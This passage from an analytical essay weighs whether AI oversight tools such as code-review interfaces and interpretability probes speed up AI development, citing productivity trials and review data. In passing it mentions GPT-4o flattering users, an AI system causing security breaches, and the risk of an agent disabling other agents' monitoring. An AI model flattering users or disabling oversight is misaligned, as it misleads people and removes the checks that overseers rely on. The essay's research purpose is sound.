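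The critic was right about the evidence in 2023. But later evidence can test Hobbhahn and Chan's view, which implies that capabilities gains should appear as interpretability becomes more useful.

### The evidence since 2023

Interpretability research has produced some gains. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) write in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that the discovery of induction heads directly influenced Mamba, a well-known design for handling long texts. They also cite robotics research that traced failures to particular training examples and achieved state-of-the-art results with a third of the original data. Potts (2025) writes in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that close study of how models track the position of words helped make today's very long inputs possible. But Potts counts almost any careful analysis of a model as interpretability, and under a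 narrower definition there would be fewer gains to count.

Potts could not point to a comparable success in safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o began flattering users excessively, people noticed from its behavior, and as far as the public knows, OpenAI fixed the problem without examining the model's internal workings. But Orgad and colleagues note that Anthropic used the internal activity of one of its Claude models in a safety audit of that model.

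Broader measures suggest that interpretability research has had a modest influence. In *From Insights to Actions*, Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) analyzed about 185,000 papers connected to two leading conferences on language technology and surveyed 138 people in the field. Most respondents thought that progress over the previous five years would have been slower, but not impossible, without interpretability and analysis research. This research had strongly influenced 22 of the 50 most-cited papers from other areas. They conclude that it probably did not drive the most influential work.

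Companies have since begun using interpretability to train models. *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026), by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a plan to see what each training example would teach a model and then choose what it learns. If a model trains on arithmetic written in pirate slang, for example, engineers could have it learn the arithmetic but not the slang. Goodfire expects this to improve alignment and to let models learn more from less data. The second benefit, if it materialized, would advance capabilities. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop* (2026), two of the company's leaders acknowledged that the techniques were immature and probably unsuitable for the most advanced models.

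The company's published results so far are mostly about reliability. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) used probes, small programs that read a model's internal activity, to estimate whether the model's factual claims were false. It then rewarded the model for withdrawing or correcting false claims. The full system reduced false claims by 58 percent, but only 10 of those percentage points came from the model making fewer false claims in the first place, and the rest came from catching and correcting them as it wrote. Scores on standard tests stayed about the same, so the method made the model more reliable but not generally more capable.

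*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) also found no gain in ability from building understandable concepts into models during training. Doing so reduced efficiency by a small, fixed amount across a thousandfold range of computing power.

Commercial interest is growing too. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* (2026) reports that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire. OpenAI's leaders spoke with Goodfire while staff were trying to understand how OpenAI's AI had caused security breaches, so OpenAI may have been interested partly for oversight.

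On balance, this evidence favors Hobbhahn and Chan over the critic. Interpretability has influenced the design and training of real models, so "almost no effect" is now too strong. But nobody has shown that it caused a large jump in leading models' abilities, so the evidence does not establish that its effects grow in proportion to its usefulness for safety.

The precedent may also understate the effect of interfaces. Citations and surveys are good for identifying ideas that inspired new designs, but interfaces mostly help by saving people time, and researchers seldom cite a tool that saved them an hour of debugging. Any acceleration from interfaces would therefore be less visible in published papers.

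### Where the argument is weakest

The argument assumes that a tool's benefits are general. This is reasonable for a coding agent, but less so for a tool that searches an agent's log for signs of deception. Interpretability researchers draw similar distinctions. Shovelain and Mckernon consider it safer to study an AI's values than its plans, because engineers could use what they learn about its plans to improve its planning. Hobbhahn and Chan consider detection methods such as probes less risky than basic discoveries about how models work.

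Specialized tools are sometimes put to other uses. In 2023, probes looked like tools for monitoring models, but by 2026 Prasad and colleagues were using them to train one. Their method improved honesty more than general ability, but it shows that people who release an oversight tool cannot control how others use it.

The argument also depends on the assumption that nobody else would have built the tool. Suppose a safety group releases a tool that makes capabilities research 5 percent faster, six months before a company would have released an equivalent. The group has then advanced capabilities by about nine days. That is still an acceleration, and *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve* rejects "others would do it anyway" as an excuse for deliberately advancing capabilities. But nine days is far less than the tool's full effect, which the five-step argument counts.

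The same reasoning reduces the credit a safety group can claim. If a company would have released an equivalent review screen six months later, the group has added only six months of better error-catching. Linus Lee claims that the market supplies too few new interface designs. If he is right, some tools will not exist for years unless somebody funds them, and the funder is responsible for more of both the oversight they provide and the acceleration they cause.

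## The case that one improvement can do both and must be measured

On the third view, a tool's effects on oversight and acceleration depend on who uses it and for what work, not on the tool alone, as the other two views assume. The same review screen can help a hospital's programmers catch a dosing error and help an AI company's engineers finish their next model a week early. This view so calls for measuring both effects, and measuring them again when the work changes.

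### Differential technological development

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, proposed differential technological development because he doubted that bans would work. He argued that somebody will probably develop any technology with large commercial potential, and that a single breach of a ban on the most dangerous technologies could be fatal. He thought people have more influence over how fast technologies arrive and in what order. In biotechnology, for example, he wanted to promote vaccines and sensors while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

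Bostrom called a development "neutral" from a security perspective if it helps offense and defense equally, unless a responsible country made it. By that standard, a coding agent that speeds up safety and capabilities research equally would be neutral, except that it would leave less time for slower work such as lawmaking.

Nielsen shows that whether a technology reduces risk can depend heavily on circumstances. Ronald Reagan proposed a shield against nuclear missiles, which seems purely defensive, but many analysts thought it would make war more likely because a country that no longer feared retaliation might strike first. Nielsen thinks the effect of brain-computer interfaces will depend on choices made during their development, such as who owns them and how secure they are. He concludes that people should regularly re-evaluate whether a line of work reduces risk and get independent evaluations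 from diverse sources.

He also observes that markets supply safety well when the harm to customers is obvious and immediate, as in plane crashes, and poorly when it is delayed, hard to measure or spread across many people. Interfaces involve both kinds of harm. Companies have a reason to stop an agent from deleting the wrong file, because the programmer notices at once, but no customer notices if a tool causes a dangerous AI system to arrive a week sooner.

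Companies already have strong reasons to make AI more useful, so *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) argues that governments and charitable funders should first fund the alignment work that reduces large risks most relative to how much it increases usefulness. The paper also warns of a "dangerous valley", in which a system is safe enough for its developer to profit from releasing it but not safe enough for the release to benefit society. A review tool could move a product into that valley if it prevented most of the errors that cost the company money but few of those that harm other people.

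### What the two words cover

*Deconfusing "Capabilities vs. Alignment"*, a post on the forum LessWrong about interpretability research, argues that "capabilities" and "alignment" each cover too many things to compare usefully. It separates capabilities improvements within the current way of building AI, such as better settings for an existing model design, from discoveries that lead to a new way. "Alignment" is broader still, and even "interpretability" covers several techniques that could affect capabilities differently.

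The post suggests that most interpretability research would do little for everyday improvements, because engineers already test small changes too quickly for the tools to help. Another forum member, habryka, offered the counterexample of tools that display what is happening while a model trains, which often speed up that testing. These displays are interfaces that let an engineer see sooner that a training run has failed, though they add no new idea about how to build AI. They may also let the engineer see that the model is learning something it should not.

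According to the post, a researcher should also ask how much effort others will put into using a technique for capabilities, and what they will achieve, compared with what would happen if the researcher never published it. That is much harder to answer than whether the technique *could* help capabilities, since almost any useful technique could.

### Crediting only a better balance

In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) propose a test based on the observation that greater intelligence can help or harm safety. A more capable model may avoid accidents, but it can also do more damage if misused. So a researcher who raises a safety score by making the whole model more capable has not clearly made anyone safer. Hendrycks and Mazeika call the added general ability a capabilities externality, a side effect of the safety work.

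They ask researchers to take two measurements:

1. How much does the method improve a safety measure, such as the model's ability to recognize unfamiliar inputs?
2. How much does it improve measures of general ability, such as accuracy at labeling ordinary photographs or scores in video games?

Hendrycks and Mazeika credit a method if it improves the balance between safety and general ability, most clearly when it raises the safety score and leaves general ability unchanged. In their example, image models that label photographs more accurately also tend to be better at recognizing unfamiliar inputs, so a researcher could appear to make progress on safety just by training a more accurate model. But some methods improve the recognition of unfamiliar inputs without adding much accuracy, and Hendrycks and Mazeika would credit those.

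Some researchers object that they need more capable models to study certain long-term safety problems. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that many important safety problems don't require such models, and that the rest of the field will advance capabilities anyway. But they leave a difficulty with their test unresolved, because the two parts of the "safety-capabilities ratio" they describe are measured in different units. If a method adds five points of safety and one point of general ability, somebody still has to decide how many points of safety are worth a point of general ability. Only a method with almost no effect on general ability avoids that decision.

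### Safety scores that track general ability

Hendrycks later worked with a larger team to test existing safety benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers use to compare models. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, first gave each of several dozen language models a capabilities score. They took the models' results on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning and computed the single weighted combination that best captured the differences between models. They then ranked the models by this score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the rankings agreed:

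capabilities correlation = corr(capabilities score, safety score), taken across models

A correlation of 100 percent means the rankings are identical, and one near zero means they are unrelated. About half of the safety benchmarks tracked general ability closely. A company could improve its scores on these by training a bigger model and then present the result as safety progress. The paper's term for this is safetywashing. Other benchmarks measured something separate. For instance, more capable models were more likely to repeat a user's opinion, so scores for avoiding this had a correlation of about −67 percent with general ability.

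The results most relevant to interfaces are those for scalable oversight, which is research on how people can supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully judge. Two question sets used in these experiments, GPQA and QuALITY, had correlations of 77.7 and 88.8 percent, while the ability tests correlated with one another at only 67.5 percent on average. Ren and colleagues conclude that both are really capabilities benchmarks and that many oversight methods are repackaged ways to improve models' answers.

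The first conclusion is sound, but the second doesn't follow from the correlations. GPQA consists of very hard science questions, so stronger models answer more of them correctly. An oversight experiment can use the same questions but keep the model fixed, and test whether people with a new tool can tell the model's right answers from its wrong ones. A correlation across models cannot show whether that tool works.

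The paper considers holding the model constant too weak a safeguard, because later researchers tend to stop doing so once a benchmark becomes popular. It favors measures that exclude general ability by design. For example, the Brier score, a common measure of whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy, had a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy itself, while a measure that isolated the mismatch had a correlation of only 20.1 percent. The verifiability formula has the same weakness as the Brier score when it uses plain accuracy.

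### Why these measures do not transfer to interfaces

A new review screen doesn't change a model's scores on photographs, games or science questions. Tests of the model also don't measure how fast an AI company works, so the second measurement that Hendrycks and Mazeika propose would show no capabilities externality even if the screen halved the time the company needed to finish its next model.

The correlation method has a different problem. It compares many models on one test, whereas a study of interfaces has to test several interfaces on people while keeping the model fixed. Those people also respond to the tool, and may check more carefully, take on more work or stop reading once the screen looks reassuring. Unlike a model's benchmark score, an interface's effect depends on what its users do with the time they save.

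A trial of an interface would therefore have to measure both how much work people finish and how many errors they catch. It would also have to record who adopts the interface, because extra output at an AI company speeds up the development of stronger AI in a way that extra output at a hospital does not.

### The review bottleneck

A project has a review bottleneck when human checking, rather than the production of work, limits its speed. The bottleneck changes how much a review tool speeds up the project.

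Suppose a software change takes 4 hours of human work to write and 4 to review, for a total of 8 hours. If a better interface halves the review time, each change takes 6 hours, and the team's output rises by a factor of 8 / 6, or about 1.33.

Now suppose the team first gets a coding agent that cuts the human time spent on writing to 0.4 hours. Each change takes 4.4 hours, nearly all of it review. The same interface then cuts the total to 2.4 hours, and output rises by a factor of 4.4 / 2.4, or 1.83. If w is the writing time and r is the original review time, the speedup from halving review is

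speedup = (w + r) / (w + r/2)

As w falls toward zero, the speedup approaches 2. The interface saves two hours per change in both cases, which is a quarter of the work in the first case and almost half in the second. Oversight tools therefore speed up work more as production becomes automated. A funder who judged this interface harmless when people wrote most code would need to reassess it.

The calculation assumes that people can move freely between writing and reviewing. If separate groups do the two jobs, the slower group limits output. A review tool can then double output when review is the slower job, but has no effect on output when writing is slower. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) explains the bottleneck this way and cites data that the vendor Faros AI collected from more than 10,000 developers. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98 percent more changes into their software,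 but their review times rose by 91 percent and their bug counts by 9 percent. These teams may have differed from others in ways besides their use of AI.

The same numbers show why companies may be tempted to skip review. A team that stops reviewing cuts its time per change from 4.4 hours to 0.4, an elevenfold increase in output. Some companies already skip review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) reports that the software company StrongDM instructs its agents that humans must not review the code.

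The case against review tools depends on what a company would do without them. If it would keep reviewing slowly, a faster tool speeds it up. But if it would stop reviewing, the tool may preserve some human oversight and cause no acceleration. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of a company that chose something in between. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged changes per engineer. The total number of changes eventually reached 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. The share of changes that any person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19 to 84 percent.

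Those percentages understate the shift, because the total number of changes also grew. For every 100 changes at the start, there were 310 later, and the number with no human reviewer rose from roughly 11 to about 99, a ninefold increase. People at the company were also doing more oversight than before, since reviews with a written human comment rose from about 39 to 65, but the share of changes that got such a review fell from 39 to 21 percent.

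### Counting the errors that get through

The number of errors that review misses is

missed errors = n × e × (1 − d)

where n is the number of changes, e is the share of changes that contain an error and d is the share of those errors that reviewers catch. Suppose a team reviews 10 changes a week, 10 percent of them contain an error, and reviewers catch 60 percent of the errors. The team misses 10 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.4 errors a week. A better interface raises the share caught to 80 percent, and the team now gets through 30 changes a week. It misses 30 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.6 errors a week. Reviewers have become much better at their job, and more errors reach users.

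With a constant error rate, the total stays the same when output grows by a factor of

break-even growth = (1 − old d) / (1 − new d)

Break-even growth here is 0.4 / 0.2, or 2. The interface reduces missed errors if the team produces fewer than 20 changes a week and increases them if it produces more. For interfaces, break-even growth is roughly equivalent to the balance between safety and general ability. Both effects are measured in missed errors, so they can be compared directly. The measure leaves out any acceleration of AI development, which a company could cause even if it missed no errors.

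Whether to count total errors depends on the harm they could do. In ordinary software, each change also brings some benefit, so a customer may prefer 30 changes with 0.6 errors to 10 with 0.4, since that halves the errors per change. The total matters more when one error could do irreversible damage, such as an agent disabling the monitoring of other agents. Hendrycks and Mazeika similarly write that a society can accept some ordinary failures but not even one permanent catastrophe.

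### Where the saved time goes

Suppose the team's reviewers have 40 hours a week, and each review takes 4 hours and catches 60 percent of errors. A new interface lets them review equally well in 2 hours. Suppose a second review of the same change catches 60 percent of what the first missed, and that partial reviews follow the same pattern. The reviewers can use the saved time in several ways.

| Use of the saved time | Changes per week | Errors caught | Errors missed per week |
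|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new interface | 10 | 60% | 0.40 |
| All on more output | 20 | 60% | 0.80 |
| All on more checking | 10 | 84% | 0.16 |
| Split between them | 14 | 73% | 0.38 |

The same interface can double missed errors or cut them by more than half. It can also let the team produce 40 percent more with slightly fewer missed errors, if managers hold output at that level. The figures for extra checking overstate the benefit, because a person who misses an error once will often miss it again for the same reason.

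Surveys suggest that extra output tends to absorb the time saved. Newman and colleagues interviewed 24 developers and surveyed 2,590 at a large software company where most already used AI to help with reviews. Sixty-eight percent said AI had made their own reviewing faster, and 78 percent said it had made it better. But developers who used AI for review found it slightly harder to keep up with the volume than those who did not, perhaps because people with the most to review are the most likely to seek help.

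Forty-seven percent of the developers also said that, since AI-assisted coding began, they more often did a less thorough review than they wanted, while 19 percent said this happened less often. Pressure to review faster had increased for 42 percent and decreased for 13 percent. One developer said of colleagues, "they want an approval, they don't want a review." These are self-reports from one company and don't measure errors, but they fit the first use of saved time better than the second. They also suggest that employers can change the outcome, because the developers rated organizational support for review and more checking by code authors before submission among the most helpful remedies.

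### Anthropic's automated reviewer

Human review can slow down AI development. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) predicts that engineers will stop writing code and only review it, and warns that if they cannot keep up with the company's Claude models, "human review will become the bottleneck to AI development." It also reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck at the company. These are the conditions under which a review tool would most speed up Anthropic's development of stronger AI.

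Anthropic responded with an automated reviewer, which it offered to customers in March 2026 in *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*. Several agents search a proposed change for bugs in parallel, check one another's findings to remove false alarms, and rank the remaining bugs by severity. A review takes about 20 minutes on average. The share of Anthropic's code changes that received substantive review comments rose from 16 percent before it used the system to 54 percent afterward. In one case, the reviewer flagged a one-line change that would have stopped users from logging in to a service, and the engineer said they would not have caught the problem alone.

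At that point the system could not approve changes, so it was a critique assistant, a model that points out possible flaws to help a person judge AI output. Anthropic reports that engineers marked fewer than 1 percent of its findings as incorrect, which suggests that false alarms were rare. But neither this figure nor the number of comments measures the share of errors the system catches.

Anthropic's analysis of past incidents on claude.ai, its public chat service, comes closer. Anthropic found that automated review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind those incidents. Its engineers had already missed these bugs, so the reviewer would have added to human checking. If it catches a third of all the errors that people miss, two-thirds still get through, and break-even growth is 1 / (2/3), or 1.5. Anthropic's code output per engineer had tripled in the year before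 the March launch. With the same error rate and equally careful human review, tripling output would double the number of missed errors, even with the automated reviewer.

Those conditions may not hold, because newer models may make fewer errors. In *Claude Reviewing Claude*, a blog post about the team that builds Claude Code, paddo (2026) reports that the team's merged changes more than doubled between June and September 2026, while the share it had to reverse fell by more than 40 percent. If changes had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40 percent, reversals would have risen by 20 percent (2 × 0.6 = 1.2). Both real figures were somewhat larger, so the total could have risen or fallen. Counting reversals also misses silent defects, which pass the available checks and give no outward sign, because nobody reverses a change they believe is working.

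According to *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang et al., 2026), once the team had thorough reviews of most changes, it began aiming for the least human review time that does not increase reversals or incidents. The team chose to reduce human checking while holding known failures steady, when it could have kept human checking steady and reduced failures. This is a reasonable goal for a software product, but for oversight it means that people look at less of the work as the automated checks improve, and that the team relies on reversals and incidents to learn when it has cut human review too far.

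The human role has narrowed since March. InfoQ's *Anthropic Outlines its AI-Powered Code Review Process for Claude Code* (2026) describes how the team now bases human approval on risk. According to paddo, a classifier reads each change to determine how much human approval it needs, which can be none. The AI reviewer is no longer a critique assistant for changes that need no approval, because there is no person for it to assist.

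Claude writes about 90 percent of Claude Code, and every automated reviewer in the process is also a Claude model. If the models share blind spots, several layers of review will catch fewer errors than their separate catch rates suggest. In paddo's own work, a different model reviewed 51 changes that Claude had already passed and found a serious bug in 29 of them. One programmer's records cannot establish a general rate, especially if paddo sought a second review mainly for difficult changes. Other companies will soon have reason to measure this rate themselves, since Anthropic has begun testing Claude Ship. *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck* (Smith, 2026) describes the product as a set of agents that review pull requests on GitHub.

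## Do AI coding tools make programmers faster?

The case that better interfaces speed up AI development depends on AI tools saving people time. Since 2022, researchers have tested this in randomized trials, which randomly assign who can use an AI tool or which tasks they can use it for. The earliest trials found gains, but a 2025 trial found that AI slowed experienced programmers down. Newer evidence points to gains again, but their size is very uncertain. Nearly all the trials compare AI with no AI, so they cannot separate the effect of a better interface from that of a better model.

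### The Copilot trials

*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment on GitHub Copilot, which was then a code completion tool. In May and June 2022, the researchers had 95 professional programmers, hired through a freelancing website, each write a simple web server in JavaScript. All of them could search the internet as usual, but only a randomly chosen group had Copilot. The job was finished when the program passed 12 automatic tests, and pay ranged from $160 for finishing within half an hour to $20 for taking more than two and a half hours.

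Programmers with Copilot took 71 minutes on average, 55.8 percent less than the 161 minutes taken by those without it. The 95 percent confidence interval for this reduction, the range of effects that fits the data reasonably well, runs from 21 to 89 percent. The averages include only the people who finished, 35 of the 45 with Copilot and 35 of the 50 without it. A later trial at Google found a smaller gain of about 21 percent (*How much does AI impact development speed?*, 2024).

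A timed exercise leaves out much of what slows programmers down, such as understanding other people's code. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer et al., 2025) studied Copilot in ordinary jobs at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. The companies gave randomly chosen developers or teams earlier access, and the researchers counted the pull requests each developer completed per week.

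| Company | Developers | Experiment | Change in completed pull requests | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1,746 | Sept. 2022 to Apr. 2023 | +27.4% | 12.9 points |
| Accenture | 320 | July to Dec. 2023 | +17.9% | 18.7 points |
| Electronics manufacturer | 3,054 | Sept. to Oct. 2023 | +54.0% | 42.6 points |
| Combined | 4,867 in the analysis | | +26.1% | 10.3 points |

The standard error measures how much an estimate would vary by chance. The true effect usually lies within about two standard errors of the estimate, so the combined gain could be from about 6 to 46 percent. Only Microsoft's result is clearly different from zero on its own.

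The estimates are this imprecise partly because many developers didn't take up the offer. At Microsoft, only 8.5 percent of those with access signed up in the first two weeks. Two reminder emails in February 2023 raised this to 42.5 percent, but the company gave everyone access in April. The figures in the table estimate the effect on developers who adopted Copilot because of the offer, so a company that only offers the tool should expect a smaller gain. Cui and colleagues also left out a second Accenture experiment, because layoffs had affected 42 percent of its participants and the data on Copilot use were missing. Including that experiment, with Copilot use estimated, lowers the combined gain to 21.3 percent.

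The effect on quality seemed to differ between companies. At Microsoft, reviewers approved a larger share of pull requests. At Accenture, developers tried to turn their code into a working program almost twice as often, but the share of successful attempts fell by about 17 percent. This suggests that some developers accepted Copilot's suggestions and then ran the code to see whether it worked.

### METR's 2025 trial

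Both kinds of evidence had weaknesses. Many simple web servers exist online, so Copilot's model had probably learned from similar code. Pull requests can also become more numerous without any extra work getting done, if developers split their changes into smaller pieces. METR, a research organization that tests the abilities of AI systems, tried to avoid both problems. In its trial, developers chose real tasks from their own projects and described them before chance decided whether they could use AI. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, then compared how long the tasks took:

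change in time = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

Sixteen developers earned $150 an hour to complete 246 tasks on projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code. When the developers could use AI, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in chat window and agent, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

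The tasks took 19 percent longer with AI. The confidence interval runs from 2 to 39 percent longer, so the slowdown could have been very small. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20 percent. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a 39 percent cut and machine learning specialists a 38 percent cut.

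Screen recordings show that with AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, but they also had to write prompts, wait for the model (4 percent of their time), and review and clean up its output (9 percent). They accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI, and they knew their projects so well that they needed little help. The projects were large and complicated, the AI was unreliable, and it lacked information that the developers had never written down. The trial was too small to test these explanations separately. If these explanations are right, some of the slowdown might disappear with a stronger model, and some with an interface that made it easier to give the model the information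 it lacked.

Becker and colleagues think the same tools could have saved a lot of time on small new projects or unfamiliar code, so the result does not mean that early-2025 AI slowed everyone down. Some developers said working with AI took less effort, which may explain why many kept using Cursor even though it had not made them faster.

### Why the next trial probably understated the gain

METR began a larger trial in August 2025, as agents such as Claude Code were becoming popular. The following February, METR (2026) reported results from 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had returned from the first trial took 18 percent less time with AI, with an interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. The 47 new recruits took 4 percent less time, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more. Both intervals include the possibility that AI made no difference,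 but exclude a slowdown as large as the first trial's 19 percent.

METR thinks the real gain was probably larger. More developers than before refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, so the trial lost people who expected AI to help them most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably added to the refusals.

In METR's surveys, 30 to 50 percent of participating developers said they had left some tasks out of the study because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours by hand.

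Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours by hand. AI makes no difference to eight of them and cuts the other two to half an hour each. All ten then take 17 hours instead of 20, a saving of 15 percent. If the developer leaves the two tasks that AI speeds up out of a trial, the trial will show no saving.

Agents also made it harder to measure time. Developers often worked on something else while an agent was running, or ran several agents at once. If a developer records an hour for a task but spent 50 minutes of it on other work, the recorded time is six times what the developer actually spent on the task.

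*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a reanalysis of METR's data, estimated a 6 percent speedup overall, but 12 percent on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. This suggests that developers could partly predict where AI would help, and that the tasks they withheld would have raised the average. Still, 12 percent is much less than the tenfold saving one developer described. METR describes its data as only very weak evidence for how much the speedup has grown since early 2025.

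METR is considering several new designs, each with drawbacks. It could assign some developers to work entirely with AI and others entirely without it. They would then have less reason to withhold particular tasks, but more of them would probably refuse to take part. METR could also set the tasks itself, as Peng and colleagues did, but that would lose some of the realism that made the first trial valuable.

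### Speed uplift and value uplift

A survey avoids the refusals, because nobody has to give up AI to answer it. Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers, academics and founders, how much AI tools increase the speed and value of their work. The median answer for speed, based on the time AI saves on tasks, was 3x. METR asked about value in three different ways, and the medians were between 1.4x and 2x. One question was how long it would have taken to deliver equally valuable work without AI, and another was how many copies of the respondent, all without AI, their team would need to hire to replace them.

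The two kinds of uplift differ because people change what they do when some work takes less time. METR (2026) explains this with the example of an engineer who works eight hours a day, half on documents and half on pull requests. Each document or pull request takes an hour, so the engineer finishes four of each. AI then halves the time for a pull request, while a document still takes an hour. If the engineer still splits the day equally, they finish four documents and eight pull requests. That work would have taken 12 hours without AI, so the speed uplift is 12 / 8, or 1.5x.

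But the extra pull requests may be worth less than the first four. METR's example gives the value of a day's work as

value = √(documents × pull requests)

The value rises from √(4 × 4) = 4 to √(4 × 8) ≈ 5.7, so the value uplift is only about 1.4x. Speed uplift also depends on which tasks the researcher counts. The engineer's original four documents and four pull requests would now take six hours instead of eight, an uplift of 1.33x. Under METR's assumptions, the order is always

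speed uplift on old tasks ≤ value uplift ≤ speed uplift on new tasks

The gap grows when AI has a larger effect. If a pull request used to take five hours and now takes one, the same engineer has a speed uplift of 3x on the new tasks and a value uplift of about 2.2x. These numbers are close to the survey's medians, so the respondents' answers about speed and value could both be right.

In extreme cases, AI makes a task so quick that people do it even though it hardly matters. METR calls these "Cadillac tasks". For example, a researcher might have an agent build an interactive dashboard that would have taken days by hand but does little for the project. The speed uplift is then enormous, but the value uplift is close to 1x. METR considers value uplift the better guide to how much AI tools speed up AI research, because building three times as many dashboards does not get the next model finished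 three times sooner.

There are several reasons to doubt the survey's figures. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed responded, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply. Participants in the 2025 trial had overestimated their time savings by about 40 percentage points. METR's own staff, who knew about that result, reported the lowest value uplift of any group. METR also looked into seven people's claims of a value uplift of at least 10x on two or more questions. It could inspect the public work of only two, and concluded that both had exaggerated.

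### Evidence from the newer agents

Other studies track developers' records at a much larger scale, without assigning tools at random. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) examines Microsoft in early 2026, when its engineers began using Claude Code and Copilot CLI, two agents that people control by typing in a terminal. The researchers used the output of engineers who never adopted either tool to predict how many pull requests early adopters would have merged without the tools. The adopters merged 24 percent more than predicted (interval 14.5 to 33.7 percent).

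The gain lasted for the whole study, about four months. In an earlier study of Cursor in open-source projects, the gain had disappeared by the third month. To check their method, Murphy-Hill and colleagues repeated the calculation as if the adopters had started in October 2025. They found a change of −1.1 percent, close to the zero expected when nothing has happened. But the adopters chose to use the tools, and they may have differed from their colleagues in ways that this check would miss. The researchers work for Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells Copilot.

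More code does not necessarily lead to more finished software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) analyzed records from more than 100,000 GitHub developers to estimate how AI tools affect commits, the small changes developers save as they work. The estimated cumulative gains were 40 percent for autocomplete, 140 percent for interactive agents and 180 percent for autonomous agents. The gains in software releases were much smaller. In four major app marketplaces, the researchers found a moderate increase in new apps but no increase in total app use.

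They attribute this to the steps that people still do, and estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort is 0.25. An elasticity this low means that extra AI effort is a poor replacement for missing human effort. If the two start out equally important, a standard economic formula gives output as

output = (½ × A⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where A and H are AI and human effort relative to their starting levels. Doubling the AI effort raises output by only 21 percent, and even unlimited AI effort raises it by no more than 26 percent. If these estimates are right, an interface that helps people through the remaining human steps could speed up a project more than an agent that writes code faster.

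These studies are also hard to combine because they measure different things. Wittig and Mailach (2026) reviewed the field in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* and counted 187 different measures of productivity or related outcomes, while a single study typically used about five. They conclude that AI assistants can support productivity but that the evidence does not justify a simple answer for every setting, which is a fair reading of the trials too. In 2026, AI probably saves most programmers time, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how much.

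### Separating the interface from the model

Most of the randomized trials gave one group both a model and an interface and gave the other group neither, so they cannot separate the effect of the interface from that of the model. Peng and colleagues, for example, compared programmers who used an OpenAI model through code completion with programmers who had no AI. Comparing trials over time does not separate the two effects either. Between METR's two trials, the models became stronger and many developers moved from working in an editor to directing agents. Either change, or both, could explain why AI no longer appeared to slow developers down.

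The Microsoft study comes closer, because its engineers had already had Copilot's completion, chat and editor agent for some time. The 24 percent is the gain from adding a terminal agent to other AI tools. The study also compared two terminal agents, Copilot CLI and Claude Code. Engineers merged 24.9 percent more pull requests in weeks when they used Copilot CLI than in weeks when they used neither, and 11.4 percent more in weeks when they used Claude Code. This was surprising, since public comparisons at the time generally favored Claude Code. Murphy-Hill and colleagues suggest that engineers may have used the tools for different work, or that Copilot CLI suited Microsoft's way of working better. The researchers did not assign the tools at random or hold the model fixed, so the difference could come from the interface, the model, the tasks or the people.

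*The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024), an early experiment, compared interfaces more directly. It gave 243 people, mostly computer science students, 35 minutes to complete as many short programming tasks as they could. Some had no AI, and the rest had either autocomplete or a chat window, with models of several strengths. Within each model family, people performed about equally well with autocomplete and chat, but they rated chat as much more helpful. As in METR's first trial, people's opinions of a tool were a poor guide to how much it helped them.

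The experiment did not completely isolate the effect of the interface, because the autocomplete groups used base models and the chat groups used versions trained for conversation. With only 25 to 35 people in most groups, it could also have missed a moderate difference. Participants often complained that the AI lacked information about what they were trying to do, and users of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models did not complain about this significantly less often than users of weaker models. Developers in METR's first trial reported a similar problem. A better way to give the model information might therefore help even when a stronger model does not.

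*The Programmer's Assistant* (2023) describes an even earlier project, a chat tool that used the same OpenAI model as Copilot, so the two tools differed only in user experience. The model behaved in more varied ways in the chat tool. This shows that an interface can change what people get from a model, but not that it makes them faster.

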